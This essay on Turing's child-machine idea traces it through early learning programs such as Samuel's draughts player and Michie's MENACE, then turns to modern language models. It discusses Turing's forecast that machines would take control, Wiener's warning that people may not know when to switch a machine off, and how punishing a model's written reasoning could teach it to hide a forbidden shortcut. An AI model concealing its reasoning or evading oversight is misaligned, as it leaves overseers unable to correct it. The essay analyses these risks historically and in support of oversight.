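The comparison with a gardener slightly overstates what the machine's teacher would know. A gardener knows what will come up because other people have planted the same kind of seed many times. The teacher of the first educated machine would not understand how it worked and would have no experience of how such machines turn out. A well-tried design would give later teachers that experience, but the early ones would have to work without it.

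The surprises Turing had in mind were also mild. He admitted that machines surprised him largely because he calculated hurriedly and carelessly, assuming, for example, that the voltage in two places should be the same. At worst, a surprising answer in the imitation game makes the machine lose. He does not ask in this passage what an ignorant teacher should do about a pupil that could cause harm.

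### The schoolmaster and the mechanic

In his "heretical theory" talk of about 1951, Turing wanted to make the teacher's ignorance a requirement. He had proposed educating a machine by selecting its experiences, but he saw that someone could easily arrange them so that they automatically built the machine up into a form intended beforehand. He called that "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as putting a man inside the machine.

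He therefore divided the work between two people. A highly competent schoolmaster would teach the machine, but must have no detailed knowledge of its inner workings. The mechanic who built the machine would keep it running, and must take no part in the teaching. If the mechanic suspected that the machine had been operating incorrectly, he could put it back to an earlier position and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there.

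Turing said that this procedure would serve only to test the mechanic's good faith, and that nobody would use it in the experimental stages. It is meant for demonstrations, to convince sceptics that the machine really learned what it seems to have learned. He was not recommending that teachers in general avoid finding out how their pupils work.

Turing's own experiment of 1948 would have failed the test, because he was both schoolmaster and mechanic and worked out the P-type machine's whole table before he gave it a single correction. He then used pleasure and pain to install entries he had already chosen, which is very close to what he later called cheating. When he described an ignorant teacher in the 1950 paper, he was therefore describing the kind of teaching he hoped would replace what he had done with the P-type.

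A mechanic could get around the rule, at least if the machine includes a random element, as Turing recommended. By repeatedly finding excuses to restore the machine, the mechanic could have the same lesson repeated until it went well. Picking the best of 64 attempts gives the mechanic up to six bits of influence over the result, and enough such choices would amount to secret teaching. A reliable test would need a record of every restoration and the reason for it.

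### A small program that outsiders could not predict

People can also fail to predict a machine that learns nothing. Turing reported setting up a small programme on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried.

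Turing was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He agreed that nobody could write a complete set of rules of conduct, such as "stop at a red light". But he distinguished these from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People may obey such laws even if nobody has found them. Turing argued that if observation could always uncover these laws, someone watching any digital machine should be able to learn to predict it within a reasonable time, "say a thousand years".

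Arithmetic supports his confidence. There are about 10¹⁶ sixteen-figure numbers. Someone who tried one every two seconds, day and night, for a thousand years would get through about 16 billion of them, or fewer than two in every million.

An observer would have to work out the programme instead, and the replies would probably contain enough information to do it. Each sixteen-figure reply carries about 53 bits, so if Turing's 1,000 units were binary digits, about nineteen replies could in principle single out his programme from all those of the same size. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such programmes, or about 10³⁰¹, and Turing knew of no quick way to find the right one.

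This ignorance differs from the schoolteacher's. Turing could work out any reply in advance because he wrote the programme, but an outsider who saw only the replies could not. The example also shows that a machine can be unpredictable without being intelligent, which poses some difficulty for another of his ideas.

### Intelligence as an emotional concept

In his 1948 report, under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing argued that how intelligent a thing seems depends as much on the observer's state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it, we feel little temptation to imagine that it is intelligent. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them has found out its rules. "Emotional" here refers to the observer's response,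 and Turing was not saying that an intelligent machine must have feelings.

Turing illustrated this with chess. A person with pencil and paper follows written rules for choosing moves, and so acts as a "paper machine". A rather poor player then plays either against this person or against another poor player, without knowing which. Turing wrote that he had tried something like this himself, and that the player might find it quite difficult to tell the difference. Anyone who had read the rules would have no such difficulty, and would presumably think less of the paper machine's intelligence.

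Turing took the idea further in the 1952 BBC discussion, saying that one might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". A thinking machine would then be one that did interesting things without our really understanding how. Jefferson took him to mean that nobody knows the wiring of the human brain. Turing said that was not his point, because "we know the wiring of our machine" and it still sometimes did something unexpected. He added that one could have predicted this in principle, but it was usually too much trouble, and anyone who predicted everything a computer was going to do might as well do without it.

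Newman thought it unfair to belittle the machine once its workings were known. He compared this to looking through binoculars at the beautiful pictures on the walls of the old churches in Ravenna and objecting that they are only little coloured stones with cement in between. Copeland points out that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky later held much the same view as Turing, comparing intelligence to the "unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear as soon as someone discovers them.

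This is a convincing description of how people react, but it does not work as a definition of intelligence. No outside observer could predict the output of Turing's number programme, but few people would call the programme intelligent. Conversely, a reader can follow every step of a good proof and still think its author was clever. Turing said only that one might be tempted by the definition, so he may have seen the problem.

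This idea also implies that the schoolmaster, who is not allowed to look inside the machine, would be more inclined than the mechanic to call the pupil intelligent. Someone other than the schoolmaster should therefore judge the result.

### Initiative and growing up

The teacher's ignorance matters because Turing wanted the pupil to do more than repeat its lessons. In 1948 he used the word *initiative* for whatever intelligence requires in addition to discipline, and admitted that this would have to serve as a definition. He saw the task as finding out what initiative is in people and trying to copy it in machines.

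Turing suggested two ways to give a machine both discipline and initiative. The first was to take a fully disciplined computer and graft initiative onto it. Programmers would make it do every kind of job they could, whether or not this was economical, and gradually leave more of the choices to the machine. Eventually its behaviour would follow from a fairly small number of general principles. When these were general enough, nobody would need to interfere, and the machine would have "grown up". The second was to start with an unorganised machine and try to develop discipline and initiative together. Turing thought people should try both.

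Turing's use of "grown up" for the first method is slightly odd, because that method does not begin with anything like an infant. With either method, growing up means that outside correction stops. He did not say how a teacher who knows little about the machine's workings could tell that its principles were general enough for it to be left alone. The teacher could judge only by its behaviour so far, and the P-type example shows how misleading that can be.

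Turing best described a pupil with initiative in his 1947 lecture. He said that people then treated computers as slaves, giving them only jobs they had thought out in detail. He then imagined a machine that could modify its own instructions when there was good reason to. After a while the instructions might have changed "out of all recognition", and the machine might still be getting the kind of results its makers wanted, only much more efficiently. It would be like a pupil who had learned much from a master and added much more by working alone. Turing felt that one would then be obliged to regard the machine as intelligent.

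In 1948, Turing answered the objection that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects its maker's. He said this was like giving a teacher the credit for a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that the teaching had worked, but would not claim the results unless he had actually passed them on to the pupil. He would have foreseen in broad outline what the pupil might do, but none of the details. This is almost the same as the partial prediction Turing described in 1950.

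Turing did not expect the pupil to add much. "No man adds very much to the body of knowledge", he said in 1947, so it would be unfair to expect more from a machine. He also thought the machine must have contact with people so that it could adapt to their standards.

In the 1952 discussion, Turing hoped for a snowball effect, in which a machine would learn more easily the more it had already learned. It would also start doing some things its teacher had planned to teach but had not yet taught. If this did not happen, he thought, the machine was lacking something. He gave analogy as an example. Someone who cannot see why "not not green" means green may understand at once when told that it is like crossing the road twice. Turing imagined that the brain saves parts by using the same ones to remember both patterns, so an idea that cannot reach the right place by one route can get there by another.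 If some mechanical explanation of this kind was right, he said, a digital computer could do the same. Jefferson replied that there was no such explanation in terms of actual nerve cells.

Newman asked how a machine could invent a concept that its programmer did not have. The Greeks had no single idea covering both whole numbers and the numbers used to measure lengths, and mathematicians had only recently formed a general notion of kinds of number. Turing suggested that the machine could combine words more or less at random and give the combinations marks for various merits. It might begin by grouping rain, hail, snow and sleet as "precipitation". Newman thought this would take far too long, and Turing agreed that it would be "shockingly slow" unless the machine kept improving its methods. The marks seem a bigger problem than the speed, because somebody has to write a rule that recognises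 a useful new concept, and that is a large part of what Newman was asking about.

A pupil can also add things that nobody wants. Braithwaite had suggested in the same discussion that a machine might need appetites, and something like emotions, to learn from experience in general. Turing did not intend to teach a machine to throw "temperamental scenes", but he thought such effects were likely to appear as a by-product of genuine teaching, and that teachers would be more interested in curbing than encouraging them. He expected them to differ from human tantrums but to be recognisable as variations on them.

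### Why an intelligent pupil makes mistakes

Mistakes are another by-product of learning, and Turing regarded them as useful. Critics had said that an interrogator could identify a computer by its accuracy in arithmetic. Turing first answered that the programmers would deliberately make it get some sums wrong. Later in the paper, he added that a taught machine would make mistakes naturally, without special "coaching". The printed text says that human fallibility is likely to be "omitted", which reverses the sense, but Copeland presumes this is a misprint.

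Turing distinguished *errors of functioning*, in which a fault makes the machine depart from its design, from *errors of conclusion*, in which the machine works as designed but produces a false statement. A machine with no faults might type "0 = 1" repeatedly. A more sensible machine might generalise from experience, as a burnt child does when it avoids fire, and would sometimes be wrong.

Turing had a deeper reason for accepting mistakes. In the 1930s, the logician Kurt Gödel and then Turing had proved that certain kinds of reasoning have limits. Any machine that answers yes-or-no questions about what other machines will do must get some of them wrong or leave some unanswered. Some people concluded that a mathematician, who can always look for a new method, must be more than a machine.

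In 1947 Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. It could answer the difficult cases as well, and occasionally be wrong. He argued that mathematicians too make blunders when they try new techniques, and people forgive them and let them try again. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". In the "heretical theory" talk, he added that the danger of mistakes comes with the power to find an entirely new method, and that the most reliable people do not usually find new methods.

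Copeland suggests that learning was Turing's real answer to the mathematical argument. If a tutor gives the machine a better method each time it fails, the machine keeps turning into a different machine, and the new one may be able to answer questions that the old one could not. This works only if something comes in from outside, such as a tutor's teaching or a random element. A machine that improves itself by a fixed rule alone is still a single machine throughout, and the theorem applies to all of it. Turing's plea for tolerance is a safer answer because it does not depend on escaping the theorem.

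Tolerating a pupil's mistakes is less comfortable when the teacher does not know how the pupil reaches its answers. A programmer who has a clear picture of a calculation can often find the step that went wrong, but this teacher must check the answers some other way. That becomes harder as the pupil moves on to problems the teacher cannot solve.

### The forecast that machines would take control

Near the end of the "heretical theory" talk, Turing considered what would follow if intelligent machines were possible. He thought that once machines had begun to think, it would not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore expected them to "take control" at some stage, and cited Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters have destroyed their machines for fear of this.

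Turing also expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. In 1947 he had imagined that a computer's "masters", the mathematicians who planned its work, might refuse to hand that job over to it. To protect themselves, they would deliberately keep others ignorant by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish".

*Can Digital Computers Think?* contains a more cautious version of the forecast. Turing said that a thinking machine might be cleverer than people, and asked where that would leave us. Even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, humans as a species would feel greatly humbled. Pigs or rats might in theory supersede us too, but we have lived with them for so long that nobody worries about it. He thought the danger from machines, if it came at all, would almost certainly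 come within the next thousand years.

Copeland calls these images "comic-strip stuff", though he thinks they show that even when the only computers were tiny, Turing understood well what universal machines might do. Turing made the forecast because he expected machines to be quick, not to die and to learn from one another. He did not connect it with the teacher's ignorance, but turning off the power at strategic moments works only if somebody can recognise those moments.

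### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Like Turing, he mentioned Butler and thought machines could be original, but he drew a much more worried conclusion. The article does not mention Turing.

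Wiener first argued that people may not understand what a machhas done until long after it has finished, even if they can eventually understand anything it does. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly has already hit the wall. Machines that learn make this problem worse. Some draughts programs could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play, so they had escaped from their makers' "completely effective control". Wiener wrote that such techniques leave designers and operators without any effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

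Wiener explained why this matters by comparing it to locomotor ataxia. Patients with this disease may have perfectly good muscles, but they cannot stand up because they cannot sense what position their bodies are in. In the same way, people might have a switch that would stop a machine but lack the information that they should use it. Wiener wrote that we may not know "until too late, when to turn it off", a problem that Turing's remark about the power supply does not address.

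Wiener argued that a machine could be dangerous without rebelling. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to teach it anything would leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we must be quite sure that we have given it the purpose we really want.

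Wiener and Turing both compared computers to slaves. Turing complained in 1947 that people gave them only fully planned jobs. Wiener thought that slavery, besides being cruel, contradicts itself, because a master wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help and also completely subservient, and complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. In Turing's terms, a machine with enough initiative to be really useful will not have perfect discipline.

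The article appeared as computers were spreading quickly through industry. According to Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, American manufacturing had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. But most of them did planned work that their users understood, so they were not the machines that worried Wiener most.

Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program had learned to beat him, replied in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, unless it malfunctions, outputs nothing that somebody has not put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion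 and people are as mechanical as machines.

Turing would readily have accepted the last option. In 1950 he compared the mind to an onion. Each time we explain an operation of the brain mechanically, we strip off a skin, and we may find in the end that there was nothing inside except skins.

Samuel was right that a program can be explained without magic, but this does little to answer Wiener's main point. The bottle factory, which has no will of its own, carries out its owner's stated intention, and the owner is ruined because he stated it badly and found out too late. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" can also go wrong even when they follow the rules exactly, if nobody has worked out what the rules lead to. His reply is stronger against the idea that machines might come to want power for themselves, an idea that Wiener's references to Butler encourage.

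Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier article by Wiener, praising it as level-headed and noting that Wiener had seen no great harm in computers in 1952. Samuel thought that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. This was a fair judgement of the computers of 1981. But Samuel also wrote that people had used them mainly to store and process information, which is work that somebody plans in advance. Two decades of such work are weak evidence of what happens when people rely on machines that learn.

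### Looking inside a modern pupil

Developers of today's language models are in much the position that Turing described. A model is a network of simple units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its *activation*, as the model processes text. Developers can print every activation, so they know their machine's wiring, as Turing knew his. *Interpretability* research tries to find out what the activations mean.

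Turing already knew what form his P-type machine's table took, so working out what was inside it was easier for him than studying a language model is for researchers today. They have all the numbers that make up the model, but they don't know in advance what form to look for.

Even if researchers learned to read single neurons, they would still be far from understanding the whole model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's answer depends on twenty neurons, and that researchers have a 90 per cent chance of working out what each one does. The chance that they work out all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. This calculation is crude, because success with one neuron might well help with the next. But knowing what every neuron does would not by itself explain what they do together.

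Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it gives its answer. This is easier than studying neurons, but it helps only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing. Training could make that reasoning less accurate, for example if developers punish a model whenever they read in its reasoning that it took a forbidden shortcut.

By Turing's definition, a punishment discourages whatever came shortly before it, not just what the teacher had in mind. Here, that includes both taking the shortcut and mentioning it, and the model could avoid the punishment by giving up either. If it stopped mentioning the shortcut but kept taking it, anyone who read its reasoning might think the punishment had worked, and the teacher would know less than before.

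Developers who want to keep learning from a model's written reasoning therefore have a reason not to penalize the model for what it writes there. Such a policy would slightly resemble Turing's 1951 rule, because it would keep inspecting the machine separate from teaching it. Turing wanted to stop the teacher from using knowledge of the machine's insides to fake its education, while these developers would want the reasoning they inspect to remain reliable.

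## The first teachable programs, 1951 to 1968

Within about a year of Turing's 1950 paper, others had begun to write teachable programs. Anthony Oettinger found the idea in *Mind*, Christopher Strachey heard Turing talk about it on the radio, and Donald Michie had discussed it with Turing during the war.

### A small child sent to the shops

Oettinger, who had just graduated from Harvard, spent a year at Cambridge's Mathematical Laboratory, home of the EDSAC, the world's second stored-program electronic computer. In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Mendon-Plasek (2023) recounts that his supervisor, Maurice Wilkes, had introduced him to Turing's paper by October 1951. Oettinger thought it "funny as hell in parts". He wanted to know whether one could give a machine more freedom without getting nonsense from it.

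One of the two programs Anthony Oettinger wrote, the shopping program, simulated what he called "a small child sent on a shopping tour". Proudfoot notes that he described it as a child machine. Its world contained eight shops. When the operator first asked for an article, the program visited shops at random until it found one that stocked it, memorising some of the other goods it saw on the way. The next time the operator asked for that article, it went straight to the right shop. If only one shop sells the article, trying the eight in random order takes 4.5 visits on average, so remembering the shop saves an average of 3.5 visits.

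Oettinger argued that this programme could pass a version of the imitation game in which the interrogator may ask only where a given article is sold. He meant this as a criticism, since the programme could learn where articles were sold but could never learn to do anything else.

His other program, the response-learning programme, had no particular task. The operator typed a number as a stimulus, the programme answered with another number, and the operator sent a third number to show approval or disapproval. Approval made the programme more likely to give the same answer to that stimulus again, until the answer became a habit. Oettinger added two further features:

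- Random fluctuations sometimes made the programme give an unusual answer. This let it make mistakes, but it also let the operator teach it something new, because a teacher can approve only of an answer that the pupil has actually given.
- Habits decayed slowly, so the programme gradually forgot whatever nobody reinforced.

These features avoid the worst fault of Turing's P-type machine, which could never unlearn a definite entry. Mendon-Plasek connects the noise and the forgetting with the work of Donald MacKay, a physicist in London whom Oettinger visited in February 1952.

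Oettinger also hoped to talk to Turing, and planned to attend a meeting of the Ratio Club, a London discussion group on cybernetics, where Turing was due to speak that month. Later that spring he wrote home that the man he had most wanted to talk to had had to plead guilty to "gross indecency". By then he was also disappointed with his own results, and called the final version of his article "somewhat pessimistic". The response-learning programme had learned to match some numbers with others, a much simpler task than shopping. Oettinger's *Programming a digital computer to learn* (1952) appeared in the *Philosophical Magazine* that December, and Robin Gandy, one of Turing's executors, kept a copy.

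Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built computers at Birkbeck College in London, described similar programs in a 1953 textbook, apparently borrowing them from Oettinger without credit. They called the subject "machine learning". They suggested that a trainer could use encouragement and punishment to teach a program that printed random digits to print π instead. This is Turing's "Casabianca" lesson with digits in place of letters, and it would be almost as slow. A program that never repeated a wrong guess would need 5.5 guesses per digit on average, even after a thousand digits, because the digits it had already learned would not help it predict the next one.

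### Strachey's letter and Samuel's draughts program

Strachey, a schoolmaster at Harrow, was writing a program to play draughts. He wrote to Turing in May 1951, after hearing *Can Digital Computers Think?* on the radio, and called the comparison between making a thinking machine and teaching a child "absolutely fundamental". He thought the first task was to get a machine to learn with a teacher's help, as a child does. The machine would later have to learn from experience without a teacher, and Strachey believed he had "the glimmerings of an idea" of how it might do so.

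Strachey agreed with Turing in the letter, but he said that the talk fitted what he had already been thinking, so the letter does not show that Turing gave him the idea. Strachey's draughts program did not learn, but it gave Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, something to build on. In a July 1959 paper, Samuel described his own basic program as quite similar to Strachey's. By 1955 he had a version that learned, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956.

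No computer can play draughts by following every line of play to the end, because a full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead, gave each position it reached a score, and picked the move that led to the best score if the opponent also played well. The score was a weighted sum:

score = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Samuel himself fixed the weight of the most important feature, the difference in the number of pieces. He also supplied a list of 38 other features, most of them measures of position. The program used 16 of these at a time, found weights for them, and replaced the ones that seemed useless with others from the list.

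Samuel had no human teacher to tell the program which positions were good, and the only available measure was the score he was trying to improve. He therefore had the program compare two scores. Suppose it scores its position at 4. After it has moved and its opponent has replied, it looks several moves ahead and arrives at a score of 9. Looking ahead usually gives a more reliable score, so the first one was probably too low. The program should have given more weight to the features that counted in its favour and less to those that counted against it.

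Samuel's program received many lessons in each game, whereas a teacher who announced only the winner would have given it one. The games in his first series averaged 34 moves a side, and about 20 moves in each game led to a correction.

To practise, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three of these the program assumed that Alpha was on the wrong track and set its largest adjustable weight to zero. Samuel reported these results for the first 28 games:

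| Games | Won by Alpha | Lost by Alpha | Standard of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | Improving, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | Approaching better than average |

Alpha lost most of its last seven games even though its play had improved. Beta copied Alpha's weights whenever Alpha won, so Alpha's opponent kept improving too. A program that practises against itself therefore needs some outside test of its progress.

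The learning was also erratic. A bad move by the opponent could make the program overrate its own earlier position. The program also tended to credit positions that allowed a spectacular move rather than the quieter moves that had prepared it. Samuel made the program respond more cautiously to signs that its position had been better than estimated, allowed it to trace some changes further back, and introduced new features less often. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, and its weights were much steadier.

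Samuel tested rote learning too. In this version the program saved positions it had met, along with their scores. When a three-move search reached a saved position whose score came from an earlier three-move search, the program had in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 saved positions, it played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that improving the middle game would take at least twenty times as many positions. The version that adjusted weights played weak openings but a good middle game. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

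Samuel concluded that in eight or ten hours of play, a computer could learn to play better than the person who had programmed it. This is strong evidence against the view that a machine can do only what its programmer knows how to do, but the program did not start as a blank notebook. Samuel had given it the rules, the method of looking ahead, the list of features and its purpose. He pointed out that if he had reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would have learned to play increasingly good "give-away" draughts, in which a player tries to lose pieces. The program could not have discovered from experience that this was the wrong game.

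Samuel chose this design deliberately. He wrote that one could instead train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which should eventually produce a general-purpose learner. But the networks people could build were so much smaller than an animal's that he expected no practical results for a long time. An organised program was far more efficient, although somebody had to reprogram it for each new task. Samuel therefore decided against something like Turing's unorganised machine. The debt to Turing that he acknowledged was for an idea from chess, the "dead" position, which is quiet enough for a program to stop looking ahead and work out a score.

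### Friedberg's machine and blind search

Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tried the more general kind of learning at IBM in the summer of 1957. He wanted a machine that could do things without anyone telling it exactly how. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he used an IBM 704 to simulate an imaginary computer called Herman, connected to a "teacher" and a "learner".

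Herman ran programs of 64 instructions. The instructions were random at first, so most did nothing useful. The teacher set a simple problem, such as reading two binary digits and writing 1 in a certain place only if both were 1. Herman ran its program, and the teacher reported whether the answer was right. The learner kept a record for the instructions that might occupy each location and, as Friedberg explained, favoured the one most often associated with success. Over many runs, good instructions were supposed to replace bad ones.

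Herman solved some very simple problems, but it took roughly a thousand times as long as picking whole programs at random would have. Friedberg told the Crimson that he was "not satisfied by the way it came about". He thought he was as close to his ultimate goal as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

A much smaller program shows what went wrong. Suppose it has two instructions, each either X or Y, and works only if they match.

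| First instruction | Second instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | Works |
| X | Y | Fails |
| Y | X | Fails |
| Y | Y | Works |

A learner that tries all four programs will find that X and Y have each succeeded once and failed once in first place, and likewise in second place. Half of the possible programs work, but the learner can't tell from its records which instruction to use in either place. Whether an instruction is good or bad depends on the others in the program, but Friedberg's learner scored each location separately.

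This explains why the learner was no better than chance. It was in fact much worse, probably because it changed its program a little at a time. If a program of 64 instructions fails, most programs that differ from it by one instruction will fail too, so Herman could spend a very long time trying slight variations on a hopeless program, whereas a random search would move on to a very different one.

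Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, tried to improve the method. They compared machines with and without the scoring system and concluded that scoring individual instructions could help. But even the improved machine was slightly slower than pure chance, and the improvements may have helped mainly by making the search more random.

Friedberg and his colleagues had more success when they divided a problem into parts and tackled them in order of difficulty. A school syllabus does the same, and writing one requires someone who knows which parts are easy. Turing had expected a teacher to do more than say "right" and "wrong", and Friedberg's experiments show that a machine can learn poorly when a teacher does nothing else.

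### A machine made of matchboxes

Donald Michie built a machine out of matchboxes that played noughts and crosses and learned quickly from reward and punishment alone. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, and described it in 1961.

MENACE always moved first. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) counted 287 positions in which it might have to choose a move, although later accounts give 304. Positions that were rotations or reflections of each other counted as one. Each position had its own matchbox, with the board drawn on the front and coloured beads inside. Each colour stood for a square where the machine could play.

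To play a game, the operator:

1. finds the box for the present position, shakes it and tilts it forward, so that the beads run down to a V-shaped partition;
2. makes the move shown by the first bead to arrive there, and leaves the box open;
3. makes the opponent's reply, finds the box for the new position, and repeats the process until the game ends;
4. rewards or punishes the machine by changing the contents of every open box.

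After a defeat, the operator took away the bead that had determined each move. After a draw, the operator added one more bead of the chosen colour to each open box, and after a win, three. Michie counted a draw as a success because neither player can force a win at noughts and crosses.

He also wanted late moves to change faster than early ones, since they probably affect the result more, so he put four beads of each colour in the opening box, three in boxes for the machine's second move, two for its third and one for its fourth. The opening box had only three colours, for a corner, a side and the centre, because the other squares are equivalent to one of these. For a machine that opens in a corner and chooses its fourth move from three different squares, the table gives the chance that it will repeat each choice the next time it meets the same position.

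| Result of the game | Opening move | Fourth move |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 4 in 12 (33%) | 1 in 3 (33%) |
| Defeat | 3 in 11 (27%) | 0 in 2 (0%) |
| Draw | 5 in 13 (38%) | 2 in 4 (50%) |
| Win | 7 in 15 (47%) | 4 in 6 (67%) |

After one defeat, MENACE is slightly less likely to open in the corner, but it can never play the same fourth move from that position again, because no bead of that colour remains in the box. This penalty is harsh if an earlier mistake had already lost the game. Unlike the P-type machine, MENACE can unlearn what a reward has taught it, but it cannot recover a move once the last bead for that move is gone.

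Michie played 220 games against MENACE over two days. At first he won easily. The machine soon stopped using every opening except the corner, and after about twenty games it was drawing consistently. Michie then tried unsound moves, hoping to lead it into positions it had not met. This worked until the machine learned to handle these too, and he stopped after losing eight games out of ten.

Each game could give MENACE at most 1.58 bits of information, so the whole tournament could have given it only about 350 bits, or little more than one bit per box. That was too little to learn the whole game, but MENACE learned the part that Michie's moves led it into, which was enough to beat him.

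### Why reward was enough for MENACE

MENACE and Herman received much the same kind of teaching, but MENACE had three advantages. First, it used separate boxes for different situations. Second, a bead always referred to the same move in the same position, whereas the effect of one of Herman's instructions could change completely whenever another instruction changed. Third, although the value of an early bead depended on later moves, the later boxes changed faster, so the earlier ones could gradually adjust to them.

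MENACE, which moved first, also had some success from the start. When Michie simulated the game on a Pegasus computer, he found that if both sides played at random, the opening player won about twice as often as its opponent. MENACE could therefore learn something from nearly every game, whereas a learner that rarely succeeds gets little feedback except that it has failed.

Finally, noughts and crosses is a tiny game. Michie wrote that his method requires few enough choice points to list individually. Draughts has too many, so Samuel needed features that applied to positions the program had never seen.

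The Pegasus simulation played about a game a second and could make either player a learner. It also changed the form of the reward by multiplying the odds of choosing a move. If a move with odds of 2 to 3 (a 40 per cent chance) led to a win and the multiplier was 2, its odds became 4 to 3 (57 per cent). Two learners playing each other were both close to expert standard after a few hundred games. A learner whose opponent played at random did worse, because it met far more positions, and it never became infallible. Michie thought the rewards had almost certainly been too strong, so that the program formed preferences from too little evidence and never quite lost them.

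He then made the rewards relative to the learner's recent results. A draw now counted as a success for a player that usually lost and as a failure for one that usually won. Schoolteachers often mark this way, so that the same result stops earning praise as the pupil improves.

### Balancing a pole

Michie and R. A. Chambers applied the same idea to a physical skill in BOXES, a program they described in 1968. It had to balance a pole hinged to a cart on a short track by pushing the cart left or right at each moment. It failed if the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of the track.

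A moving cart's situation consists of four quantities: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. These vary continuously, so there is no list of positions like those in noughts and crosses. Michie and Chambers divided the range of each quantity into a few grades, and every combination of grades became a box, giving roughly two hundred boxes. For each box, the program recorded how long it had lasted after pushing left there and how long after pushing right, and it chose the direction with the better record.

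In a simplified example, pushing left in one box has led to a total of 100 further steps over five occasions, an average of 20. The average for pushing right is 18, so the program pushes left. This time the pole falls five steps later. The program reduces the weight of its old records by a tenth, so that recent experience counts for more, and adds the new result:

new average for left = (0.9 × 100 + 5) ÷ (0.9 × 5 + 1) = 95 ÷ 5.5 = 17.3

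The average for right is still 18, so next time the program will push right.

Nobody had to judge each push, because the fall itself ended the lesson. The method also assigned blame sensibly, giving a low figure to a push made just before the fall and a high figure to one made long before it. But the program depended on how its makers had drawn the boxes. If one box covered two situations that needed opposite pushes, no amount of practice would teach the program to tell them apart.

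Muggleton cites BOXES as an early example of Turing's simple child. BOXES also connects Turing, through Michie, to modern reinforcement learning, since Sutton and Barto have acknowledged that Michie and Chambers's pole-balancing work influenced their own.

### What Michie took from Turing

That connection rests largely on Michie's testimony. He recalled that at Bletchley Park he, Turing and the mathematician Jack Good had formed "a sort of discussion club" around Turing's "astonishing" idea of a child machine. He said the idea gripped him, and he resolved to make machine intelligence his life's work as soon as this became feasible. If he remembered correctly, Turing was talking about educating machines several years before writing any of his surviving texts on the subject.

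Michie recalled these conversations long afterwards, but his career fits his account. He took up machine learning when few people in Britain were working on it, and he stayed with it. His testimony is better evidence for the source of his ambition than for the source of his methods. In the 1963 article, he explains MENACE in the language of experimental psychology and lists only his own 1961 article as a reference.

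Oettinger and Michie may have heard about parts of Turing's 1948 report before its publication in 1968, but the resemblance between their machines and Turing's P-type does not show that they copied his design. Anyone who knew how psychologists trained animals, or had read Turing's two sentences on reward and punishment in *Mind*, could have arrived at something similar.

At Edinburgh, Michie went on to build the Freddy robots, which learned to assemble a toy from blocks. Meanwhile, much of AI turned to expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's knowledge of a single field. Proudfoot reports that Michie criticised attempts to reach human-level intelligence through expert systems because they neglected Turing's child machine.

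Michie's early machines did not meet Turing's requirements. MENACE's operator could only add and remove beads, and could not tell it that the centre is a good square. In 2001 Michie said that AI was part of the way to a child machine, because programmers had learned how to acquire knowledge and represent it in a program. He said they still had to build a machine that understood enough language to be "educable, both by example and by precept".

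## How far modern machine learning follows Turing's plan

Today's language models meet the condition Michie set in 2001, since people can teach them both with examples and with instructions in ordinary language. Their developers also use some version of nearly every part of Turing's plan.

| Part of Turing's plan | Nearest equivalent in a language model of 2026 | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
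| Child programme | The design of the network, its random starting numbers and the rule for adjusting them | Well. It is short compared with what the model learns |
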